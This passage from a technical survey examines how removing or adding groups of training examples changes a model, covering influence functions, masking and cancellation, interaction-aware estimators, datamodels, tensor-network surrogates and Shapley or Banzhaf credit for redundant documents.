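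Taking the mean of four numbers is also a linear regression, with a single constant feature, so every hᵢⱼ is ¼. The formula again gives an effect of +3 for removing 2 and 4.

### Masking and cancellation

Hu and colleagues show that removing c identical copies with leverage h has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. For the pair above, this ratio is 3.5. It grows without limit as ch approaches 1, so each copy can look almost irrelevant even when the fit depends heavily on the copies together. Statisticians call this masking. (How to divide the credit between such copies is a separate question.)

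A line through the origin, fitted to data with Σx² = 100 and Σxy = −100, has a slope of −1. Adding two copies of the point (100, 100) raises the slope to 0.990. Removing one copy then lowers it only to 0.980, but removing both returns it to −1, a change about 200 times as large. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, prove that as such a pair moves further from the origin, the effect of removing either point alone tends to zero, while the effect of removing both does not. This holds even if the two points' labels differ by any fixed amount.

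Interactions between examples can also make the effect of removing a group smaller than the effect of removing just one member. Suppose two examples have leverages of 0.3, a cross-leverage of −0.2 and residuals of 1, with a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 1. Removing them separately raises the test prediction by 0.14 and 1.43, but removing both raises it by only 1.22, less than removing the second alone. Raising the first example's label by 1 raises the test prediction by 0.1 when the second example is present, but lowers it by 0.19 when the second is absent. Removing the first example therefore raises the prediction in the full dataset but lowers it once the second has been removed. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation.

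### Can summed estimates still rank groups?

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well summed influence estimates work for logistic regression. They used five datasets, including hospital records, emails and images. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, then retrained the model without each group. To make the test hard, they formed many groups from examples with similar features or gradients.

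The estimates ranked the groups in nearly the same order as retraining did, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99 for test predictions, test losses and the loss on the removed examples. But the estimates were usually too small, often by a lot, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

The underestimates have the same main cause as in linear regression. For a random group, the estimate is too small by roughly the fraction of the data removed, as it is for a mean. This shortfall is similar for all random groups of the same size, so it barely affects their ranking. It can be much larger for a group of similar examples, because they may supply most of the curvature in some direction. Koh and colleagues confirmed that a Newton step using the remaining data's curvature closely predicted the results of retraining on most of their datasets.

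Adding examples has the opposite effect on curvature, so first-order estimates tend to be too large. In linear regression, the exact formula for addition has I + M in place of I − M. If two identical new examples each have xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x = 0.3, the first-order estimate for adding both is 2 times the estimate for adding one, but the actual effect of adding both is 2/1.6 = 1.25 times that single-example estimate.

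The good rankings are not guaranteed. Koh and colleagues constructed datasets on which the first-order estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs for some groups. Even when every group consisted of copies of a single example, they could make the correlation low by giving the groups very different leverages. They left open why the rankings are so much better on real datasets.

### Adjusting for each example's leverage

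Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a simple correction and a partial answer to that question. They divide each example's first-order estimate by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is its leverage. In logistic regression,

hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability and H is the Hessian of the summed training loss. This equals a separate Newton step for each example, but needs only one matrix inversion for the whole dataset. The rescaled scores are still additive, so they give 2.86 for the pair of identical examples, not 5.

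Ignoring cross-leverage can be reasonable when a model has many features, because the feature vectors of different examples then tend to point in nearly unrelated directions. Suppose a linear regression has 2,000 training examples and 1,000 independent random features. The leverages average 0.5, so a typical first-order estimate is half the true effect, while a typical cross-leverage is only about 0.01. These small interactions still add up as the group grows. Rubinstein and Hopkins's analysis suggests that the rescaled scores stay accurate for groups much smaller than N/√d, where N is the number of training examples and d is the number of features. In this example, N/√d is about 63.

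They tested the method on logistic regressions for images, emails and sound recordings, removing 0.1% to 5% of the training examples. The rescaled estimates were usually close to the retraining results, while the ordinary ones were too small. In another test, they added a mislabelled picture, such as a car labelled as a truck, to the training data. Rescaling gave a much better estimate of how removing the picture would change the model's answer for it.

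They explain the earlier correlations by suggesting that most examples in a dataset may need similar rescaling. The ordinary estimates would then be too small by a common factor but would still rank groups correctly. In a task of classifying cats and dogs, however, the factor varied with how they chose the groups, and the ordinary estimates ranked the groups wrongly.

Individual leverage can't fully explain why large groups' effects are underestimated. Koh and colleagues' hospital dataset had 20,000 examples and only 127 features. Leverages add up to at most the number of weights, so they averaged no more than about 0.6%, and rescaling would hardly change a typical score. The underestimates for large groups in that dataset must come mostly from the curvature that the members remove together.

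### Finding the most influential group

With additive scores, one can search for the most influential group of k examples by taking the k highest scores. Hu and colleagues prove that this can fail even in linear regression. First-order scores can pick the wrong example even when k is 1, because they can underestimate the effect of an example with high leverage. Scoring each example by its exact individual effect solves that problem, but the search can still miss a masked pair or choose two examples whose effects partly cancel.

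An adaptive search removes the top example, refits the model, recomputes the scores and repeats. This can avoid cancellation, because after the first removal it measures how much removing each remaining example would add to the total effect. But it does not always overcome masking. Suppose two unrelated examples have separate effects of 2.0 and 1.8, and the dataset also contains the identical pair from before. An adaptive search for two examples removes the unrelated ones, for a total effect of 3.8, although removing the pair would have an effect of 5.

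In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the adaptive search usually found more influential groups than one-time ranking did. This held for a linear regression on concrete strength, a logistic regression on waveforms and a small neural network on MNIST. For the neural network, the researchers averaged over five models to reduce the effect of the random seed.

Huang and colleagues studied the related problem of whether removing less than 1% of the data can reverse a study's conclusion. They cite an influential microcredit trial in which removing 15 of more than 16,500 households produced a statistically significant effect with the opposite sign. Checking every group of 16 households would take more than 10⁴⁶ years at one second per analysis, so researchers rely on approximate searches.

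They created three datasets in which removing at most 1% of the points reverses the slope of a fitted line:

| Dataset | Slope with all points | Slope without the outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points and one extreme outlier | about 1 | about −1 |
| 1,000 points and a distant cluster of 10 | 0.52 | −0.99 |
| 1,000 points with almost no spread in x, and a cluster of 10 | 7.40 | −1.04 |

First-order scores failed on all three datasets. In the first, the outlier at x = y = 1,000,000 has leverage so close to 1 that the first-order estimate of its effect is about a billion times too small. Scoring each point by its exact separate effect found the single outlier but failed on both clusters, because each cluster's members masked one another. Rubinstein and Hopkins's rescaled scores equal these exact effects in linear regression, so they would also fail on both clusters.

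An adaptive search using exact effects passed every test, including those on real data. Hu and colleagues proved that such a search can fail to find the most influential group of a given size, but Huang and colleagues only required it to find a small group that reversed the conclusion. In the datasets with clusters, each removal also made the remaining outliers easier to find. Huang and colleagues found artificial datasets on which the search fails, but no realistic ones.

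### Two kinds of curvature

Removing a group shifts the weights by some amount Δ, and that shift changes the measurement m. To second order, the change is

∇mᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀH_mΔ,

where H_m is the Hessian of the measurement. Additivity can fail at either stage. The first cause is curvature of the training response: the weights don't shift in proportion to how much of a group's weight we remove, because the curvature of the remaining loss changes along the way. The second is curvature of the measurement. Even if the shifts from two examples add up to Δ₁ + Δ₂, the quadratic term also contains the product Δ₁ᵀH_mΔ₂.

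In the linear regression examples, only the training response mattered, because a prediction is linear in the weights and so H_m is zero. The opposite happens when the measurement is the loss on the full training set. Hu and colleagues point out that every first-order score is then zero, because the gradient of this loss is zero at the minimum, so the whole effect comes from the measurement's curvature.

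The measurement's curvature also helps explain the exception that Koh and colleagues found. In logistic regression, the test loss curves upwards, so ½ΔᵀH_mΔ is never negative. This term makes an increase in the loss larger and a decrease smaller, so it counteracts the usual underestimate for groups whose removal lowers the loss.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, correct for the training response. Let s be the first-order estimate of the shift in the weights, p the fraction of the data removed, and K the inverse Hessian of the average training loss times the group's average Hessian. Their estimate of the shift is

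s/(1 − p) + [p/(1 − p)²](K − I)s.

The first term adjusts for the size of the group. The second term adjusts for how the group's curvature differs from that of the whole dataset, and is zero if they are the same. The second term contains products of one member's Hessian with another member's gradient, which describe how removing one example changes the effect of removing another. The formula ignores third derivatives of the training loss and treats the measurement as linear.

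On MNIST with logistic regression, the correction helped most for large groups and for groups of images from the same class. When Basu and colleagues removed more than 36% of the data at random, the correction usually improved the estimates' correlation with retraining by over 40%. For same-class groups, it improved the correlation by at least 15% at every group size. But for a neural network with two hidden layers, neither the original nor the corrected estimates correlated significantly with retraining. Basu and colleagues also used the corrected formula to search for influential groups, but they scored the results with the same formula, so this experiment doesn't show that retraining would confirm the choice.

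### The interaction-aware estimator

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, instead correct for the curvature of the measurement. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, where H is the Hessian of the average training loss, and let u_S be the sum of uᵢ over the group. The first-order shift from removing the group is u_S/N. Putting this into the second-order expansion gives

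removal: (1/N)∇mᵀu_S + (1/2N²)u_SᵀH_m u_S.

Adding a new group shifts the weights in the opposite direction. This reverses the linear term but leaves the quadratic term unchanged:

addition: −(1/N)∇mᵀu_S + (1/2N²)u_SᵀH_m u_S.

We can write the quadratic term as a sum over pairs. With κ(i, j) = uᵢᵀH_m uⱼ,

u_SᵀH_m u_S = Σ κ(i, i) + 2 Σ κ(i, j),

where the second sum covers each pair of different examples once. Only this second sum describes interactions. The first corrects the estimate for each example separately.

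Suppose the measurement is a test loss and two training examples are near-duplicates. Each has a linear term of 0.10, and κ/N² is 0.04 both for each example with itself and between the two. Removing one raises the estimated loss by 0.12, and removing both raises it by 0.28, more than twice as much. Adding one new example with these values lowers the estimated loss by 0.08, but adding two lowers it by only 0.12. A positive κ therefore means diminishing returns when we add similar examples and growing harm when we remove helpful ones.

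For logistic regression with two classes, Heo and colleagues show that

κ(i, j) = (pᵢ − yᵢ)(pⱼ − yⱼ) xᵢᵀH⁻¹H_mH⁻¹xⱼ,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability that the label is 1. If the last factor is positive, meaning that the inputs are similar in the way that matters for the measurement, the labels determine the sign. When the model predicts 0.6 for both examples, the product of the first two factors is 0.16 if both labels are 1 and −0.24 if one is 1 and the other 0. Similar examples with the same label are therefore redundant, while similar examples with different labels complement each other by showing where the boundary between the classes lies.

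The size of κ also depends on how well the model fits the examples. If the model predicts 0.99 for two near-duplicates with label 1, each residual is 0.01 and their product is only 0.0001. The estimator can then miss the interaction even if removing both examples would make the model get such cases wrong.

Heo and colleagues extend the formula to neural networks with several classes. In their experiments, average κ was highest within a single class and lowest between different classes that looked alike.

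The next table applies each method to two removals. The first removes the identical pair from the linear regression, assuming the pair is a very small fraction of the data. The second removes 2 and 4 from the four numbers and is measured by the squared-error loss on a test value of 10, which falls from 8 to 0.5.

| Method | Training-response curvature | Measurement curvature | Prediction (exact: 5) | Test loss (exact: −7.5) |
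|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | No | No | 2 | −6 |
| Rescaled influence function | Each example's own part | No | 2.86 | −8 |
| Second-order group influence | Leading correction | No | 3.2 | −12 |
| Interaction-aware estimator | No | Leading correction | 2 | −4.9 |
| Newton step, then evaluate the measurement | Yes, apart from higher derivatives | Yes | 5 | −7.5 |

Correcting for only one kind of curvature can make an estimate worse. In the second example, the first-order shift is half the true one. The interaction-aware estimator uses this shift, although it accounts for the test loss flattening as the mean approaches 10. Second-order group influence gets the shift right but leaves out the flattening. Removing half of the data is an extreme case, but both corrections shrink with the square of the group's size, so a smaller group doesn't necessarily make either one negligible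 compared with the other.

The first example also shows that the new term cannot explain the underestimates that Hu and colleagues found for groups of similar examples, although Heo and colleagues suggest that it does. Hu and colleagues measured predictions of a linear regression, for which H_m is zero and the new term vanishes, so the underestimates were due entirely to the training response.

### Does the interaction term predict retraining?

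Heo and colleagues tested the estimator on six combinations of dataset and model: logistic regression and a small neural network on MNIST, similar networks on clothing pictures and two regression datasets, and ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. For each combination, they built 50 groups, each with one random example and the 399 examples whose predictions were closest to its own (99 for the small concrete dataset). They then retrained the model from scratch without each group and measured the average test loss.

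The interaction-aware estimator had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six cases. Its correlation was up to 0.67 higher than that of ordinary influence functions, and it was clearly positive even where the ordinary estimates were close to useless. With 50 groups, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.14, so the largest gain is unlikely to be noise, but small differences between methods could be noise.

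The choice of measurement may have helped. Training minimizes the average training loss, so the average test loss is often nearly flat around the trained weights too. This makes the linear term small, so the quadratic term matters more. The gain could be smaller for a measurement with a steep slope and little curvature, such as a single logit.

Adding Basu and colleagues' correction to the new estimator should improve it in theory, since the two address different kinds of curvature, but it made little difference or substantially lowered the correlation. Heo and colleagues argue that a neural network's parameters need not change smoothly as we reduce the weight on a group, which makes a second-order expansion of the training response unreliable. The test loss, by contrast, is a smooth function of the parameters. Errors in the approximate Hessian could also contribute to the poor results, since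 the correction for the training response uses that Hessian more than once. Another approach is to fit interactions to the results of many retraining runs, which avoids expanding the training response.

### Selecting data for a language model

The same formula can help choose data to add. Starting with an empty set S, the search repeatedly adds the example i with the lowest value of

−(1/N)∇mᵀuᵢ + (1/N²)u_SᵀH_m uᵢ + (1/2N²)uᵢᵀH_m uᵢ.

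The first term rewards examples that should lower the target loss by themselves. The second penalizes overlap with the examples already chosen, and the third corrects for the example's own curvature effect. Additive scores use only the first term, so choosing examples by these scores tends to select many near-duplicates, as Tailor and colleagues also point out.

Heo and colleagues first selected MNIST and clothing pictures from pools of 5,000. Small selections based on additive scores came from only a few classes, and networks trained on them did worse than networks trained on random pictures. Adding the interaction terms made the selections about as varied as random ones and gave a lower test loss than any other method at every size tested.

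They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven tasks, they selected 13,534 examples (5%) from a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers. The table shows scores averaged over five seeds for four of the tasks, and the average over all seven.

| Selection method | GSM8K (arithmetic) | AQuA (algebra) | HellaSwag (common sense) | SQuAD (reading) | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
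| Random | 46.75 | 24.65 | 56.46 | 75.76 | 63.00 |
| Additive influence | 19.35 | 20.63 | 48.66 | 76.92 | 57.31 |
| Interaction-aware influence | 52.69 | 30.94 | 63.43 | 79.87 | 66.85 |

The comparison with additive influence isolates the effect of the interaction terms, because both methods used the same gradients and the same preliminary model. Computing these terms added about 50 seconds per task. The new method beat random selection on all seven tasks and had the highest score on five. About half of its average lead over additive influence came from GSM8K. On that task, choosing examples whose text representations resembled the target questions scored higher than both methods, at 58.44.

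These results are good evidence that penalizing overlap improves data selection, but weaker evidence that the formula predicts group effects in a language model. The formula estimates the effect of adding examples to the preliminary model's training data, but Heo and colleagues trained the final model from the original pretrained weights on the selected examples alone. They also didn't compare the formula with additive scores plus a simpler penalty for similar examples, which might produce much of the gain without estimating interactions correctly.

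## Can a model of training subsets capture interactions?

Influence functions and their corrections start from one trained model and predict how removing training examples would change it. Datamodels are instead fitted to the results of retraining on many random subsets. Their functional form determines whether they can capture interactions.

### The multilinear expansion

Let zᵢ be 1 if example i is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. We can write any subset function exactly as

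v = c₀ + Σ cᵢzᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …,

where the sums run over single examples, pairs, triples and so on. No powers appear, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. The expansion has 2ᴺ coefficients, one for each subset, so the values of v determine them uniquely. For a pair,

cᵢⱼ = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅).

If a model can answer a question only after training on two documents together, then v = z₁z₂. If training on either of two copies is enough, then v = z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂.

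A linear datamodel has only the constant and first-order terms, but fitting it can give those terms different coefficients from the ones they have in the full expansion. The function z₁z₂ has no first-order terms, yet its closest linear fit over random halves of the data is −¼ + ½z₁ + ½z₂. This predicts 0.75 when both documents are present, 0.25 when one is and −0.25 when neither is. Each prediction is off by 0.25, but the fit still explains two thirds of the variance because it gives each document a share of the interaction.

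Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, describe exactly what a linear fit keeps. Suppose each example joins the subset with probability p. Replace zᵢ with

uᵢ = (zᵢ − p)/√(p(1 − p)),

which has mean 0 and variance 1, and expand v in products of the uᵢ. Over random subsets, these products are uncorrelated with one another. The best linear datamodel therefore keeps the constant and the single-example terms of this new expansion, and its mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients on all products of two or more. Its coefficient on zᵢ is the average marginal effect of example i over random subsets. For p = ½, that is the Banzhaf value.

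### How well linear datamodels fit

Ilyas and colleagues fitted their CIFAR-10 datamodels to the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. On new random halves of the data, the predictions correlated above 0.99 with margins averaged over 100 retrained models. The fit relied on a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. Without it, 300,000 training runs gave a worse datamodel than 10,000 runs with a well-chosen penalty.

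The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because it pools 10,000 test images. Suppose the average margin had a standard deviation of 4 across images, and each image's margin had a standard deviation of 0.5 across subsets. Predicting each image's average margin, regardless of the subset, would then give a correlation of 0.99. Ilyas and colleagues report that the relationship also held for individual images, and plot three examples.

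Saunshi and colleagues found a way to estimate the error of the best linear datamodel without fitting one. They train on pairs of overlapping subsets. To get the second subset of a pair, they keep each example's status (in or out) with probability ρ and redraw it otherwise. The average product of the two measurements is

B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …,

where Bₖ is the sum of the squared coefficients on products of k examples. Measuring this curve at a few values of ρ gives B₀ and B₁, and subtracting them from the total leaves the part that a linear datamodel misses. The number of runs needed for a given precision does not depend on the number of training examples.

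They applied this to 1,000 test images, using 36,000 networks, each trained on a random half of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. For almost half of the test images, the missed part was less than 10% of the total. The fit looked best for images the networks confidently got right or wrong, and worst for images near the decision boundary.

However, the total includes B₀, the square of the average margin. If an image has an average margin of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 between subsets, the missed part can't exceed 1/26 of the total, even if all the variation comes from interactions. Near the decision boundary, B₀ is small, so the missed part can be a much larger share of the total. The pattern could therefore arise even if interactions were equally important for every image. Dividing the missed part by the variance alone would be a better test of additivity.

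### Why random subsets hide interactions

A datamodel can predict the results of training on random subsets well and still fail badly on a deliberately chosen group. Suppose ten training images are near-duplicates, and the measurement is 1 higher whenever training includes at least one of them. A random half of the data lacks all ten only once in 1,024 draws. Each image's average marginal effect is the chance that the other nine are missing, which is 1/512. A linear datamodel therefore predicts that removing all ten lowers the measurement by 0.02, but it actually falls by 1.

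This failure barely affects the test on random subsets, because it adds less than 0.001 to the mean squared error. If the rest of the measurement is perfectly additive and has a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation between predictions and results is still 0.995.

An error of size E that occurs only when k particular examples are all missing adds (1 − p)ᵏE² to the mean squared error. The error when they are all missing can therefore be up to (1 − p)^(−k/2) times the root-mean-square error on random subsets. With p = ½, this factor is 32 for ten examples and 1,024 for twenty. Saunshi and colleagues prove a bound that grows at the same rate.

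Interactions are even harder to detect with small random removals. A random removal of 1% of the data includes two or more of the ten near-duplicates only 0.4% of the time. MAGIC's near-perfect scores on such removals are therefore weak evidence of how well it handles groups of similar examples.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is also limited because it tests sums of individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which a model succeeds only if it is trained on group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, all four groups have the same Shapley value, so the sums rank all six pairs of groups equally, although four pairs succeed and two fail.

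### Removals chosen on purpose

The best evidence against this worry comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who also tested deliberate removals. For each test image, they removed between 10 and 1,280 training images, chosen by influence score, TracIn, similarity in a network's hidden layers, or the datamodel's own largest or most negative coefficients. The predicted and actual changes in margin correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite photographs.

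The sums also helped find small groups of training images that a prediction depends on. For about half of 300 test images, the estimated group whose removal would make the average model misclassify the test image contained 250 or fewer training images. Retraining confirmed that removing the estimated group was enough for over 90% of the 300 test images.

So the effects of removing examples were much closer to additive than they would be in the worst case, though the correlations somewhat overstate how close. The largest removals were 128 times the size of the smallest, and larger removals tend to have larger effects, which by itself raises the correlation. Separately, if a datamodel gives every member of a redundant group a tiny coefficient, a search through its largest coefficients won't find that group.

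Saunshi and colleagues suggest that the choice of measurement helped. Suppose each of ten related training images adds 1 to the log-odds of the correct answer, which are 5 with all ten images and −5 with none. The effects on the log-odds are exactly additive, but the probability falls by only 0.011 when we remove one image and by 0.987 when we remove all ten, almost nine times the sum of the separate effects. When the model is nearly certain, the probability changes little even if the log-odds and the margin change noticeably. Training examples can therefore interact strongly in whether they change the model's answer, even when a datamodel of margins has no such interaction.

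The size of the random subsets also affects the coefficients. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a test picture of a plane against a blue sky. If each subset contains most of the data, many similar planes always remain and no single one gets much credit. In smaller subsets, the whole group is sometimes missing, so its members share the credit for its effect. For an unusual picture that depends on a few training images, large subsets work better. In their experiments, datamodels fitted to 10% and 50% subsets sometimes picked out different training images for the same test image. If v were exactly additive, the coefficients would be the same for every subset size.

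Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, derive this dependence to second order. Let gᵢ be the derivative of v with respect to the weight on example i, and qᵢⱼ the second derivative with respect to the weights on i and j, both at the full dataset. Their result, rearranged, is

coefficient of i ≈ gᵢ − ½qᵢᵢ − (1 − p) Σ qᵢⱼ,

where the sum covers every other example j. If all the second derivatives are zero, the linear datamodel and the influence function agree. If examples can replace one another in raising the measurement, the qᵢⱼ are negative, so smaller subsets give each example a larger coefficient.

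### Kernel surrogates

Zhang and colleagues' own method, a kernel surrogate, replaces the linear function with one based on similarity between subsets. The subsets are made up of whole tasks or groups of data instead of single examples. If two subsets S and T differ in h groups, their similarity is e^(−γh), where γ sets how quickly similarity falls as h grows. The prediction for a new subset is a weighted sum of its similarities to the subsets already tried. Because the similarity is a product with one factor per group, the surrogate can represent interactions of every order. It works best when subsets that differ in only one or two groups give similar results.

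The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual measurements, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Setting | Linear | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.12 |
| A quadratic formula modulo 97 | 0.44 ± 0.09 | 0.52 ± 0.08 |
| Prompt examples, sentiment | 0.33 ± 0.05 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| Prompt examples, coin flips | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.01 |
| Reinforcement learning, ten robot tasks | 0.76 ± 0.04 | 0.80 ± 0.04 |

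The kernel did better in all five settings, but only the gain on coin flips is large compared with the variation between runs. The two settings with prompt examples involve no training. In those, a subset is a selection of worked examples to show an already trained model.

To avoid retraining, Zhang and colleagues approximate the model's output as a linear function of its weights near the starting point. Training on any subset then becomes a regression on compressed gradients, which takes seconds. The approximation changed outputs by about 0.4% to 2.4% on average in their four test settings. It makes using thousands of subsets practical, but the surrogate learns the interactions of the simplified model, so it would miss an interaction that arises because removing a group leads real training to a different minimum.

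How additive the effects are also depends on how the model was trained. In a small transformer learning the quadratic formula, the loss became more sharply curved during ordinary training, and the linear surrogate's score eventually fell to 0.01. The score stayed fairly steady with two training methods that limit curvature.

### Interaction degree and tensor rank

Adding products to the linear datamodel is a more direct way to include interactions, but the number of products grows quickly. For 24 groups, a datamodel with all products of up to three groups has 2,325 coefficients. Heidari and colleagues instead limit a different kind of complexity.

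The interaction degree of a subset function is the size of the largest product in its multilinear expansion. Its tensor rank is the smallest number of terms of the form

(a₁ + b₁z₁)(a₂ + b₂z₂) … (a_d + b_d z_d)

that add up to the function, where d is the number of groups. The function z₁z₂z₃z₄ has degree four, so no quadratic or cubic datamodel can represent it. But it has rank one, because it is a single such term with every a equal to 0 and every b equal to 1. The additive function z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ is the other way round, with degree one and rank four. Low rank is therefore a different assumption from low degree, not a weaker one.

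Low rank is plausible when a model has to combine facts. If each of m test questions requires its own set of documents, the average accuracy is a sum of m products, so its rank is at most m, however many documents each question needs. For 24 groups, a datamodel of rank four has only 192 parameters.

Heidari and colleagues fit two kinds of tensor network datamodel. The CP version is a sum of products, as above. The tensor-train version multiplies a chain of small matrices, one per group, whose entries depend on whether that group is present. This version represents redundancy compactly if interchangeable groups are adjacent in the chain.

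### A task built to contain interactions

The main test used small transformers, trained from scratch to apply three shifts in sequence, such as +4, +7 and +3, to a number modulo 31. Two of the three shifts in each sequence appeared only in the removable data, where any one of three interchangeable groups of examples could teach each shift. To learn both, the model therefore needed at least one group from each set of three. The test measured the log probability of the correct final answer.

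In the table, an error of 1 corresponds to always predicting the average. The last column gives the error of datamodels fitted to 1,024 subsets in predicting what happens when all three groups for one shift are removed from the full data.

| Datamodel | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets | Joint-removal error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Quadratic | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
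| Cubic | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| CP | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Both tensor datamodels predicted new subsets far better than the others, after training on only 0.006% of the 16.8 million possible subsets. The cubic datamodel predicted random subsets much better than the linear one but predicted the joint removals worse, which again shows why random subsets are a limited test.

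The task suits the method unusually well because Heidari and colleagues designed it to have high degree and low rank. Each set of three interchangeable groups is also missing entirely from one random subset in eight, so the relevant interactions appear often in the data. With ten interchangeable groups, only about one of the 1,024 subsets would be missing all ten. The tensor train also had an advantage because one of the two group orders it could choose from used the known assignment of groups to shifts. The CP version doesn't depend on the order. A third, tree-shaped tensor network had an error of 0.766, worse than the linear datamodel.

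Better prediction didn't always lead to better data selection. Heidari and colleagues used each datamodel fitted to 1,024 subsets to choose the best three groups for each of ten sequences. The chosen groups formed a sufficient set for all ten sequences with the cubic and kernel datamodels, and for eight with the tensor train.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

The gains were smaller in fine-tuning. In the Sport–Music experiment, ten groups of documents formed five pairs, each linking a sport with a kind of music. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, on 88 subsets. A CP datamodel explained 66.8% of the variance on held-out subsets, compared with 57.9% for a linear one. A quadratic datamodel explained 56.5%, so adding all the pairwise terms didn't help. Averaging several CP fits raised the figure to 73.4%.

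These figures are averages over 15 splits of the same runs into fitting and test sets, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.08 for the linear and single CP datamodels. They don't show how much the result would vary with new training runs. The CP fit was also somewhat unstable. A version that kept the best of eight random starts explained only 61.6%.

In the AG News experiment, Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to classify news articles. The training data had only eight groups, so they could train on all 256 subsets of the groups and compute the Shapley and Banzhaf values directly. They then checked how well each datamodel recovered these values from the results for only some of the subsets. With 128 subsets, the tensor train had a median relative error of 0.163 for Banzhaf values, against 0.170 for the linear datamodel. For Shapley values, the errors were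 0.329 and 0.356, while KernelSHAP, a method designed to estimate Shapley values, had an error of 0.123. When they combined the results for every number of subsets they tested, polynomial and kernel datamodels did better than the tensor networks.

A separate test on AG News used a simple word-counting classifier, whose training involves no randomness. With 128 of 1,024 subsets, the tensor train's prediction error was 0.041 and the linear datamodel's was 0.522. With 512 subsets, the tensor train's error was still 0.041, but CP's was 0.014 and the kernel's was 0.034. So the best datamodel depends on the number of retraining runs as well as the task.

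### The price of retraining

*DsDm* (2024) notes that regression on retrained models recovers the best linear datamodel if there are enough runs, but each observation in the regression requires training a model. Ilyas and colleagues could do 300,000 runs because each took 17 seconds on one graphics processor. The experiment with 24 groups needed about 1,300 small transformers for each of three seeds, and the AG News study took 4,608 fine-tuning runs for only eight groups. Zhang and colleagues and Heidari and colleagues used pools of 500 units, but those were prompt examples, which require no retraining.

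Interactions also take more runs to detect than separate effects. Reliably detecting a separate effect a tenth as large as the standard deviation between runs takes about 3,100 runs on random halves. Estimating the interaction of two examples requires comparing four kinds of subset, each with a quarter of the runs, so the standard error is twice as large. Reliably detecting an interaction of the same size therefore takes about 12,500 runs, or about 50,000 if it is a three-way interaction. A low-rank datamodel can need fewer runs because its parameters are shared among many interactions, but only if the low-rank assumption is roughly right.

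### Seed noise can look like interaction

Suppose the data have no effect and every subset's measurement is independent seed noise. With one run per subset, the results still define a subset function that we can expand in the uncorrelated products described above. For p = ½, the noise variance is spread equally, on average, over all 2ᵈ coefficients, and only d + 1 of these belong to the constant and first-order terms. With eight groups, that is 9 out of 256, so about 96% of the noise variance looks like interaction, and with 24 groups nearly all of it does.

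A flexible datamodel can fit this noise. Testing on new subsets protects well against this, because independent noise in one run doesn't help predict another, so fitted noise alone doesn't explain the tensor datamodels' lower held-out errors. Identifying individual interactions is riskier, because about 14 of the 276 pairs among 24 groups would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if none interacted.

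Training on every possible subset doesn't solve this problem. Heidari and colleagues fitted a separate datamodel for each seed and note that their results for all subsets describe the function for a fixed seed, not an average over training randomness. An interaction may appear with one seed but not another.

The gap between a linear datamodel's R² and 1 includes seed noise, which no datamodel can predict, as well as any interaction. Separating the two requires retraining on some subsets with new seeds, estimating the noise variance, and subtracting it from the linear datamodel's held-out error. The Sport–Music study retrained on only four of its subsets, with two extra seeds each, so its noise estimate is rough.

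However, repeating every subset would be wasteful. Suppose we train on each subset r times, the seed noise has variance σ², and the real effects that the datamodel misses have variance e². For a fixed total number of runs, the variance of each fitted linear coefficient is then proportional to re² + σ². This is smallest when r = 1, so apart from the few repeats needed to measure the noise, it is better to use a new subset for each run.

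## Who gets the credit when examples are redundant?

Suppose a model gives a certain answer if its training set contains at least one of three copies of a document. The measurement is 1 if the model gives the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and the random seed doesn't affect it. We define credit as how much the measurement falls when documents are removed.

Removing one of the three copies changes nothing, so each copy's leave-one-out credit is 0. Removing all three lowers the measurement by 1. A document's Shapley value is the average change it makes when the documents are added in a random order. A copy makes a change only if it arrives before the other two, which happens a third of the time, so its value is 1/3. For the Banzhaf value, a copy makes a difference only when added to subsets that contain neither of the others. These are a quarter of all subsets of the other documents, so its value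 is 1/4.

Suppose instead that three documents each contain a different step of an argument, and the model fails if any of them is missing. Each document then has a leave-one-out credit of 1. The Shapley rule credits whichever document arrives last, which again gives each 1/3. A document makes a difference only when added to a subset that contains both of the others, so its Banzhaf value is again 1/4.

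| Credit | Any one document is enough | All three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, each | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley, each | 1/3 | 1/3 |
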